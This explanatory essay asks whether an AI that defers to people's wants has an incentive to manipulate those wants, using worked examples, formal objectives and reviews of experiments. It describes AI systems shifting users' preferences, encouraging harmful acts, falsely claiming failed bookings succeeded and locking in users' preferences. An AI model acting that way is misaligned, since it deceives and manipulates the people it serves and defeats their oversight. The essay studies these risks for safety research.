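# Preference Manipulation and the Complexity of Deferring to What People Want

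## What does it mean to call deference the simpler disposition?

Preference manipulation means changing what people want by some route other than legitimate persuasion or information. An agent whose task is to serve people's wants can often succeed by altering those wants. Several writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, hold that an AI that defers to people would be simpler to specify than one with a full account of human good built in. This comparison seldom includes the complexity of the rule against manipulation that a deferring AI would need.

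Suppose Nora wants to write a novel, and her assistant's whole job is to bring about what she wants. The assistant can clear her calendar, read her drafts and look for an editor, and after three years she may or may not have a novel. Or it can make her evenings on the sofa a little more pleasant each week, never mention the drafts, and have another good television series ready whenever one ends. By spring, Nora no longer wants to write and instead wants the next episode, which the assistant can always supply. If the only measure is whether Nora gets what she wants, the assistant does better by getting her to want television than by helping her write the novel.

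The obvious repair is to forbid manipulation, but that requires a line between manipulation and acceptable influence, which the instruction "bring about what Nora wants" does not supply. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Nora, because she asked, how few first novels find a publisher, and she gives up writing that evening. The assistant has changed what she wants here too, but hardly anyone would want to forbid it, so the rule has to permit this answer while banning the sofa case. An assistant that instead acts on the view that writing is good for Nora has no reason to act as in the sofa case, but it also keeps steering her back to her desk after she has thought the matter over and decided, for good reasons, to stop.

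Deference is the disposition to bring about what people themselves want, whatever that is. The assistant that keeps sending Nora back to her desk instead acts on a benefactor's standard, its own conception of what is good for people, which it follows whether or not they share it. Counsel is the legitimate kind of influence on what people want, and consists of advice, argument and true information. The non-manipulation clause is whatever one must add to deference so that the agent does not manipulate the preferences it serves. Without the clause, deference looks much simpler than a benefactor's standard. Whether it stays simpler with the clause depends on what "simpler" means and on how much complexity the clause adds.

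### Wanting something and being better off for it

The contrast between the assistants rests on a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws between two ways of ranking possible worlds. One can rank them by how strongly each agent would prefer them after suitable reflection, or by how good they would be for each person. "Bob prefers X" and "X is better for Bob" are no longer equivalent once Bob cares about anything besides himself. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. An altruist who thinks that pleasure is what makes a life go well has to choose between five units for each of them and nine units for Sally alone, and picks five each. Both recipients are angry, and would still have chosen the other option after any amount of reflection.

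Philosophers generally treat the table of preferences as a matter of fact and the table of welfare as a matter of norms, which is much of the reason deference is thought to be simpler. A deferring agent can look to Nora to find out what she wants, while a benefactor needs a built-in standard, which somebody has to choose, for what is good for her. The division is less clean than it sounds, because what Nora would want after suitable reflection is not easy to observe, and "suitable" is itself a norm. Also, on one theory, a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want on reflection. A benefactor who accepted that theory would fill in both tables identically and act just as a deferring agent does. The comparison is therefore useful only for benefactors whose standard has some content of its own, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge, or the writing of novels.

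### Counting in bits

In this debate, one disposition is "simpler" than another if its description length is shorter. The description length of a thing, in a given language, is the number of bits in the shortest text in that language that specifies it completely. When the language is a programming language, mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty bits can pick one item out of about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). A row of a million zeros has a very short description, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A description of a disposition has to specify what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, including ones its designers never thought of.

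Before any evidence comes in, a simplicity prior gives a hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a clause that adds ten bits divides it by 1,024, and one that adds twenty bits divides it by more than a million.

For Nora's assistant, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of bare deference over deference with a ten-bit clause. Ten independent observations, each twice as probable with the clause as without it, would make the odds even. But only occasions on which the assistant could have manipulated somebody can provide such observations. On all other occasions the two dispositions lead to the same conduct, so even thousands of hours of helpful scheduling and proofreading would not change the odds.

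The formula is an idealisation, at best a rough model of how a neural network in training arrives at one disposition and not another. Even taken on its own terms it needs handling with care, for a start because description length depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the description length of x in U. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it does not grow with x. For very long descriptions it hardly matters. For a ten-bit clause it matters a great deal, because a translator can easily run to thousands of bits. The difference in length between two dispositions can shift by as much as 2c when one changes language, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. In a language with a single symbol for "manipulate" the clause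 is nearly free, and in a language that can speak only of the positions of particles it may be enormous. "Deference wins by ten bits" therefore has no definite content until someone names the language. A gap of a billion bits would survive most translations.

The length of a description also depends on what the learner already has. To specify the text of *Middlemarch*, a person with the book on the shelf needs only the title, while a person without it needs some three hundred thousand words. Mathematicians write K(x | y) for the length of x given y, which can be tiny even when K(x), the length without y, is huge. A system that has read most of what people have written may already have some concept of manipulation, in which case the clause might add only a few bits. Such a system will also have picked up the concept of what is good for someone, so the benefactor's standard may be shorter for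 it too. A fair comparison has to measure both dispositions from the same starting point, and it is easy to measure deference for a well-read learner and the benefactor's standard for a blank one by mistake.

### Why pointing looks cheap

The case for deference starts from the idea that human values are complex. *Complexity of value*, an article on the alignment site Arbital last updated by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-editors in April 2016, argues that an AI's goals must contain a large amount of information if it has to do right without observing humans any further. In its example, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each correction adds a requirement that the earlier ones did not imply, such as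 that relationships should be real.

Arbital supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^8000 texts of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2^7921 descriptions of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one text in 2^79 can be shortened by even ten bytes. (The article gives the share as under 1 in 1,024, which is true but far higher than the actual limit.) The count is sound, but it concerns texts picked at random, and human values are not a random text. Arbital considers the possibility that a program of perhaps a hundred states could pick out human values by rerunning evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. It excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis therefore concerns only descriptions that somebody could actually use.

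The thesis is also deliberately limited to denying that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. According to a comment under the article, a meta solution adds a level of indirection. One example there is an AI that models what people mean and want, and does that. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected well. Such specifications are pointers, which refer to people's values without listing them. "Buy whatever is on the list on the refrigerator" stays nine words long when the list grows from four items to forty, and a pointer to human values likewise stays the same size however complicated the values turn out to be. The agent still needs to know what Nora values before it can help her, but it learns this by observing her, as part of the learning about the world that a capable agent has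 to do anyway.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state the argument as an upper bound. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that loading all of humanity's preferences into an AI is at most as hard as getting it to internalise a goal that points at humanity and at what "those creatures are trying to do". They add that the target might instead be what people would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. On their account, the pointer only removes the need to list every crucial preference with the right weight while leaving room for moral progress, a task that looks hopeless. They place the whole proposal at the level of alchemy.

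This kind of bound helps only to the extent that the pointer is small, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate its size. They expect that deciding who belongs to humanity, and what people are striving for, will involve many value-laden concepts. They are also writing about difficulty, which includes training as well as specification, and a disposition that is short to state can still be very hard to instil.

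Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want" suggests where the extra description length might come from. Such an AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. It might let humanity grow and change, but steer the process so that people come to want what suits the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. Each involves a choice that the phrase leaves open, and a pointer needs twenty bits to settle twenty independent two-way choices. The non-manipulation clause rules out the last case, which is the example of Nora's sofa on the scale of a civilisation.

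Short pointers do work in practice. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander describes the hope at CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group, that one could aim a superintelligence at "do the thing humans want" and leave the rest to it. As a precedent, he cites a project in which researchers wrote a model of helicopter flight with a few free parameters, a skilled pilot flew, and the AI inferred the parameters from the flying. The pointer could be short because the researchers had already supplied the form of the answer. Nobody has such a form for human life as a whole, and Arbital concedes in a note to its article on complexity that no one yet knows a simple rule that would take in observations of humans and return their true values. The pointer argument shows that a pointer need not grow with the length of a description of human values, but it leaves open how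 long the shortest adequate pointer is.

### The hope for a simple core

Yudkowsky had earlier held a similar hope for corrigibility, an AI's tendency to cooperate when its makers try to correct it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recounts that MIRI presented the idea to researchers in 2014. Corrigibility is narrower than deference because it concerns people's decisions about the AI, not everything they want. But both approaches favour having the AI refer to human judgement over spelling out what that judgement contains.

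The primary text is Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which readers commonly credit to Yudkowsky. It describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete, possibly flawed in ways it cannot detect, and in need of outside correction. The article raises the possibility that this attitude has a compact core. Its test for compactness is whether the core would be the same if aliens were building a corrigible AI, or if an AI were building another AI. A core that passed could not depend on the details of what humans value. Arbital then offers a candidate principle and calls it simple compared with the complexity of value. The AI is to reason as though it were being built by an outside force that may have made design errors and can correct them by observing and acting, "if not manipulated or disassembled".

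Those last words are a non-manipulation clause that is already part of the principle, with no estimate of how much complexity it adds. "Disassembled" seems fairly easy to define, and an alien engineer would presumably mean much the same by it, but "manipulated" is harder. If aliens and humans would draw the line between manipulation and counsel in the same place, the clause passes Arbital's test and the core may well be compact. If each species draws the line based on its own view of good ways to change someone's mind, the clause brings back some of the complexity that the pointer was meant to leave out. For other reasons, the Arbital article calls it "unnerving" to rely on a trained-in version of the principle unless the principle turns out simple enough to write down formally and check, even if the training took only a manageable amount of data. It proposes keeping the principle as a second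 line of defence behind particular safeguards such as a suspend button.

The proposal still has advocates. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms, also of MIRI, argued for an AI that has no values of its own, defers entirely to its human operators, and is indifferent to being shut down. He thinks any grander preferences, even ones people agree with, would become distorted as the AI improved itself. If he is right, a short specification has an advantage beyond its prior weight because less in it can go wrong, but that advantage also shrinks as the clause gets longer.

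### The inequality

Let P be the length of the pointer, C the extra length of the non-manipulation clause for someone who already has the pointer, and B the length of the benefactor's standard, all in the same language and for the same learner. Deference with the clause is the simpler disposition only if

P + C < B.

Under a simplicity prior, the odds in favour of deference are then 2^(B − P − C) to 1. Some invented numbers show how sensitive these odds are to the length of the clause. If the pointer takes P = 200 bits and the standard takes B = 260, a clause of C = 10 bits gives deference a 50-bit advantage, or odds of about 10^15 to 1 in its favour. A 70-bit clause gives it a 10-bit disadvantage, or odds of 1,024 to 1 against.

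The pointer argument is a reason to think that P is small next to a full list of human values, but not that C is small. If we can't define manipulation without first saying what is good for people, C may contain a standard as long as B, and then the inequality fails however small P is. B may also be shorter than a full list of human values, since an agent's own idea of human good might be as crude as "more pleasure", although a benefactor may turn out to need a clause of its own.

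Even where the inequality holds, bare deference is always exactly C bits shorter than deference with the clause. Simplicity therefore gives the bare version, which gets Nora onto the sofa, 2^C times as much weight as the version with the clause. Anyone who expects safe deference because deference is simple needs something else in the training or design to account for the clause.

Lengths like these could matter a great deal if an AI ended up caring about people only slightly. In reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that sparing people would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference could decide whether they survive. Soares, though, thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. If a slight concern did arise, and the shortest version were the most likely,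 the sizes of P, C and B would bear on whether the AI gave people what they wish for, changed their wishes, or gave them what it judged to be good for them.

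## Why does serving people's wants give a reason to change them?

Nora's assistant could raise its score by helping her write or by getting her to want something easier. Arbital's *User maximization* (last edited by Yudkowsky in March 2016) traces this problem to how a designer writes down an AI's goal. In its example, an AI chooses its policy p to maximise X, the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The AI can raise X only by getting better at the task if the instructions are fixed before it chooses p, but if they are a variable inside X, the designer has in effect told the AI to try to get easier instructions.

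Written out in full, the quantity is

X(p) = Σ_i Pr(i | p) × Pr(success | i, p),

where i runs over the instructions the user might give. Pr(i | p) is the chance that she gives instruction i to an AI that follows p, and Pr(success | i, p) is the chance that the AI then carries it out. Both depend on p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI succeeds one time in five when people ask it to find them a publisher, and 99 times in a hundred when they ask for a list of bookshops. Months of work on publishers might lift its success rate from 0.20 to 0.25. Talking half of its users into asking for bookshops would lift X from 0.20 to 0.595, a gain about eight times as large.

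The parent entry, Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, argues more broadly that if an AI has any goal that involves dealing with its users or programmers, then by default it has a reason to "optimize" them too. An AI that wants to improve itself, for instance, also wants its programmers not to interfere. This is only the default, and some designs might remove the incentive. Deference is still an awkward case because a deferring AI is scored by people's wants, so it has a reason to change them for as long as it is scored that way. An AI with an unrelated goal has a reason to manipulate people only while it needs something from them.

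### Scoring each moment by the wants of that moment

Instructions are only the part of people's wants that they put into words, and the same argument applies to the rest. Since wants change over the years, a designer who builds a deferring agent has to decide which ones count. A natural choice is to score each moment by the preferences people hold at that moment. This is the updating objective:

U(π) = E_π[ Σ_t F(w_t, P_t) ], for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

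Here π is the agent's policy, w_t is the state of the world at time t, and P_t is what people want at time t. F measures how far the world fulfils those wants, from 0 to 1. H is the horizon, the number of moments the agent takes into account, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows π. The agent's current actions affect the later terms of the sum by changing the state of the world and, if it can influence people at all, by also changing what they want.

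To separate these routes, compare a policy that leaves people with preferences P in a world w with one that gives them preferences P′ in a world w′. At any later moment, the policies' scores differ by

F(w′, P′) − F(w, P) = [F(w′, P) − F(w, P)] + [F(w′, P′) − F(w′, P)].

The bracket that compares two worlds by the same preferences P measures help, because it judges the improvement by the wants people would have kept. The bracket that compares two sets of preferences in the same world w′ measures the gain from wanting something different. The updating objective adds the two, so an agent that maximises it will give up any amount of help if changing people's wants gains more than is lost.

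Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the same objective "real-time reward". In their model, a person's "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, determines how she evaluates whatever the AI does. They grant that the objective has some appeal, since the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. They also argue that some systems already maximise something close to it. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) usually gets its reward from clicks, and people click according to what they want at that moment. A designer could instead use the frozen objective, which judges the whole future by people's initial preferences, but that has its own problems.

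### The cello and the humming

Suppose Tomas wants to play the cello well. His assistant can teach him, but because the cello is difficult and he has a job, teaching fulfils his want only to degree 0.6. The assistant can also change what he wants. It can praise his humming, let his lessons slip to awkward hours, and send him recordings of people humming happily together, until he wants to hum instead. He can already hum, so his new want is fulfilled to degree 0.98. His original want is fulfilled only to degree 0.05, because all that humming shares with playing the cello is that both are music.

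An agent that maximises the updating objective compares 0.98 with 0.6 and chooses the humming. In terms of the brackets, the help is 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55, the gain from changed wants is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, and the total is 0.38 in favour of the change. Tomas then truthfully reports that he has what he wants, so asking him how satisfied he is would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

Changing a want takes time, so whether an agent does it can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that teaching Tomas the cello yields 0.6 a month from the start. Getting him to want humming instead takes three months, during which he still wants the cello and gets only 0.05 a month, and yields 0.98 a month after that. An agent that plans seven months ahead will teach him, because teaching yields 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and the change yields 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.07. An agent with the same objective that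 plans eight months ahead will change what he wants, because the change then yields 5.05 and teaching yields 4.8.

The gain also depends on how hard the original want was to satisfy. If Tomas had wanted only to own a cello, the assistant could have bought him one, which would have fulfilled the want almost completely and left little to gain by changing it. The incentive is strongest for wants that are hard to satisfy, including many of the ambitions that people would least like their assistant to change.

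### What the incentive requires

The incentive operates only if the agent can influence what people want, its score depends on what they want later, and some process searches widely enough to find a way to change it. The agent must also gain more score from the change than it loses by making it. Carroll and colleagues make this last requirement precise in the 2024 paper, where an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes people's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Their theorem covers a simple class of cases with two possible cognitive states, where actions have certain effects and a person who has moved to the new state cannot return. If the long-run average score after the move exceeds the best average attainable without it by some positive margin, then the updating objective creates an incentive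 for influence when the horizon is long enough.

Tomas's case satisfies the condition (0.98 against 0.6), provided he never goes back to wanting to play the cello. If that wish kept returning, the assistant would have to keep suppressing it, and the losses from doing so might exceed the gain. The theorem gives a sufficient condition in an idealised setting, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are elsewhere.

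In the paper's example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but each later one at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total rating is to convert him, even though he initially wanted never to see such material.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. Bob's numbers might exactly fit a child who hates practising scales and later loves them. The updating objective gives an agent a reason to change wants by whatever means works, whether that is good teaching or manipulation, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

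Tomas's assistant behaves well with horizons of up to seven months, but a short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. It rules out slow forms of influence and makes some others not worth the effort, but some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show it, while a system that looks further ahead may have an incentive not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one incentive and create another. A very short horizon also makes the system less useful for goals that take many steps, such as learning the cello.

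### Weak agents, and influence that nobody intends

A weak agent can follow the updating objective and look entirely trustworthy. Suppose Tomas's assistant can only find teachers, book lessons and remind him to practise. The option that scores best by his wants at each moment also best serves his wish to play, so the assistant helps him. If it later becomes able to influence him, humming becomes an option and scores highest, even though the objective hasn't changed. As with Nora's assistant, years of helpful conduct would not show whether it follows the updating objective or cares about Tomas's playing.

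"Weak" is relative to a particular way of influencing people, though. Even quite simple systems can use flattery and clickbait. We would expect an updating objective to cause small distortions early, well before any agent could replace a person's ambitions. If a system had easy ways to shift people's wants and stood to gain from using them, but didn't, that would be some evidence about its objective.

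None of this requires an intention to deceive. Training can select for influence that raises the agent's score, even if the agent never plans it. A developer might try out slightly different versions of an assistant on many users and keep whichever scores highest. If the versions that praise humming a little more warmly do better, the developer will keep them, and after many rounds the assistant will steer people towards humming without planning to. It need not say anything false either. Tomas may really hum well, and the recordings may be of real people who really are happy, so a rule against lying would not prevent this.

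### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers have used simulations to test whether such an incentive takes effect. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered several items, the user picked one, and her preferences moved towards ones she expected the recommendations to satisfy. All users' preferences began near 130 degrees. The researchers made choices more predictable near two other points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users by shifting their preferences there.

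They then compared a recommender that looked only one step ahead with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole run. Judged by the preferences users held at each moment, the long-horizon recommender scored about 31 per cent higher than the short-sighted one (7.49 against 5.71). It scored much lower when judged by the preferences users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99) or those they would have developed with a random recommender (−1.09 against 2.01). The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

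The researchers also retrained the long-horizon system after adding terms to its reward for users' initial preferences and the preferences a random recommender would have produced. Its score by current preferences fell to 5.28, while its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. This supports the view that the objective caused the original shift, since changing the reward changed the system's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setting so that a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. The experiment has only a handful of parameters and its users follow a formula, so it works best as a demonstration that the mechanism can operate.

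Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same question in language models. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the ratings in the conversations about risky choices.

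Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage violence, theft or drug use in therapy conversations with users who rewarded encouragement. It agreed with political views, however extreme. In the advice conversations, where the users were undecided, it left out the dangers of the risky option, because users who took that option later gave better ratings. The training method found these strategies simply by sampling responses at random and reinforcing the ones that did well.

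The booking conversations come closest to Yudkowsky's easier instructions. The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model often learned to claim it had made the booking. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, and users who no longer want a ticket won't mind not having one. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

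Williams and colleagues also varied how many users could be won over in this way. When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse after this training. This is another reason why good average behaviour is weak evidence, since a system may treat nearly all its users well and exploit the few who reward it for doing so.

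When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" produced by training. Training had rewarded the harmful advice whether or not the model intended to manipulate users. The researchers do not infer that it did, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reaches its answers.

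The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and say that repeated training on real users would be very expensive and might be unethical for conversations like these. The models, including those that simulated the users, were also small by 2026 standards. The researchers found the same pattern in several versions of another model, Gemma 2, the largest about three times the size of the Llama model. But their attempts to optimise over as many as ten steps were too unstable to increase the harm.

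### What studies of people have measured

Studies of real people have become more common since 2025. They measure changes in beliefs, ratings and preferences, which are easy to confuse. If Tomas comes to think that adults can't learn the cello, his belief has changed. If the assistant's flattery leads him to give a lesson five stars, his rating has changed. His preference has changed only if he no longer wants to play. A new belief can lead to a new preference, but Tomas might still want to play even if he thinks it is hopeless.

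Ratings are the easiest to collect and matter most directly to training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* appeared in 2025.

In that study, researchers gave people in conflict with somebody either sycophantic or more critical responses. Sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.62 points on the study's scale and the stated likelihood of coming back by 0.76. It also raised people's conviction that they were right by 2.12 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.43. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the responses that made people less inclined to make amends.

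A similar pattern appears in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so some of these higher ratings may reflect a real wish to hand over decisions.

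Ratings like these don't necessarily shape a model's behaviour directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that developers train to predict which responses people prefer and then use as a reward. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 responses to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more responses did not much change the share of disempowering answers. On this test, the reward favoured such answers less than the raw ratings suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

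The same researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them, and signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent. In 0.018 per cent, a user had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably changed. They acknowledge that this is weak reassurance, because their method depends largely on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. It would therefore miss someone like Tomas, who is happy.

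*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and who had paid preparation and cash prizes. These debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs about what it would do and preferences about what should happen, and the scale doesn't separate them.

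The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A stream of factual claims looks like advice, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much was inaccurate.

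A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. An AI raised giving by 21.3 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An agent with the updating objective gains less from a single attempt if the effect fades, but a system that talks to someone every day can try again. The researchers had told these systems to persuade, so the experiments show an ability to influence people but leave open whether training on people's wants would lead a system to use it.

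Few studies measure preferences directly, and several of those measure the wish to use AI itself. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had wanted at first. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

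*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points, with the largest effect at moderate strength. The increase need not involve manipulation, since someone who tries a restaurant reluctantly and likes the food has a good reason to go back. The result is relevant because an AI can nearly always satisfy a wish to talk to it, as with Nora's next episode. The researchers worry about a cycle in which such systems create the demand that they then meet.

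Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured something closer to what people want in general. In their preregistered experiment, 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Before giving advice, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text the same models had produced. The researchers told the models to help people think, without recommending a decision or promoting any values. Even so, on a standard values questionnaire, those who had talked to a model shifted towards personal over social concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to the readers. Most of the shift came from giving more weight to self-enhancement, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

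Nobody had trained these models to produce that shift, so the experiment does not show the incentive at work. It does suggest that ordinary conversations already change what people care about in varying ways, at least briefly, and a training process needs such variation to select for influence. None of the studies with real people trained a system on the wants its users came to have and then checked whether those wants had become easier to satisfy. Asking users whether they feel influenced may not be a good substitute for this test, because participants' perceptions of the models in Rahman and colleagues' study did not predict whose values had shifted.

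## Does fixing which preferences count remove the incentive?

The updating objective gives an agent a reason to change what people want because their later wants do the scoring. The cheapest repair adds no rule and only changes which wants do the scoring. A designer could record what Tomas wants on the day his assistant arrives and judge every later month by that record. This is the frozen objective:

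U_0(π) = E_π[ Σ_t F(w_t, P_0) ], for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

This objective differs from the updating objective only in replacing P_t with P_0, what Tomas wanted at the start. When we compare two policies, we score both outcomes by P_0, so changing what Tomas wants doesn't in itself raise a policy's score, and only the help counts. Lessons score 0.6 by P_0 and humming scores 0.05, so this assistant teaches him the cello.

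### Lock-in

Suppose, though, that after a year of lessons Tomas would come to prefer composing if nobody interfered. He would write a few short pieces as exercises and find that he liked writing them more than playing them. He would still pick up the cello to try out a phrase, which would fulfil his original want to degree 0.2. The assistant is scored by that original want, so it gets 0.6 a month if it prevents the change and 0.2 if it allows it. It therefore prevents the change. It might book an extra lesson on the evening of the composition class, choose exercises that leave no room for invention, and say nothing when one of his pieces is good.

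The assistant would give up a lot to prevent the change. Allowing it earns 120 months × 0.2 = 24 over the next ten years. Suppose the assistant could prevent it only by keeping Tomas away from music altogether for six years, after which he would play the cello for four. That earns 48 months × 0.6 = 28.8, which is more, so the assistant would keep him away from music.

The frozen objective removes the direct reward for creating new wants. But Tomas's wants still determine how he spends his evenings, which determines the score, so the assistant has a reason to control his wants to raise the score. It would lose that reason only if it could get him to play without wanting to, which would be little better.

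Both options therefore give a powerful agent a reason to interfere with what people want. If the preferences of each moment count, it has a reason to make people easier to please. If today's preferences count for ever, it has a reason to preserve them, including those that people would later be ashamed of. An agent that had frozen the preferences of European merchants in 1750 would probably have worked against the abolition of the slave trade. A weak agent with the frozen objective just seems kind, as it does with the updating objective, because it can't stop people from changing their minds.

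Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe both faults in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooking soup together. A person plays alongside a robot and grows to like whichever job she does. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy than someone who enjoys handling plates. A robot with the updating objective blocks the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. If she cares only about plates at first, a robot with the frozen objective stops her from ever putting an onion in a pot. It does this even when the onion is on her way and would raise the team's score, because a single onion would make her like the job a little.

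Recording Tomas's wants again every January wouldn't solve this. If the assistant has kept him from composing all year, he will still want the cello in January, and the new record will match the old one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, who will ask for more conspiracy theories whenever a designer checks once he believes in them. If the assistant plans past January, it will be scored the following year against wants it has produced, so it has the updating objective again, with yearly updates.

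A single record may also be a poor guide to what someone wants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that developers often rely on preferences from one session. People's moral preferences may be unstable, so a model trained on one session may not fit their later decisions. If Tomas answered on a bad day, he would be stuck for ten years with a frozen objective based on something he never consistently wanted.

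One promising repair is to keep the frozen objective but count more of what Tomas wanted at the start. Like most people, he presumably also wanted to remain free to change his mind. If thwarting that wish carries a penalty of more than 0.4 a month, the assistant lets him compose. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, preventing the change yields only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

But Tomas didn't want to be free to change his mind in just any way. He would welcome a change that came from experience or argument, and object to one that came from an assistant rearranging his evenings. The pointer would then depend on how Tomas himself distinguishes counsel from manipulation, which he may never have worked out precisely. Some people also don't want to be free to change their minds. A zealot may want above all never to lose his faith, and an agent with the frozen objective would make sure he kept it.

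### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues study the choice more generally. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time, consists of states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states, with a separate reward function R_θ for each state θ. Actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world. We can use any R_θ to evaluate any moment, including moments when the person is in a different cognitive state, so we can evaluate Tomas's life as a composer by the preferences he has as a cellist, and vice versa.

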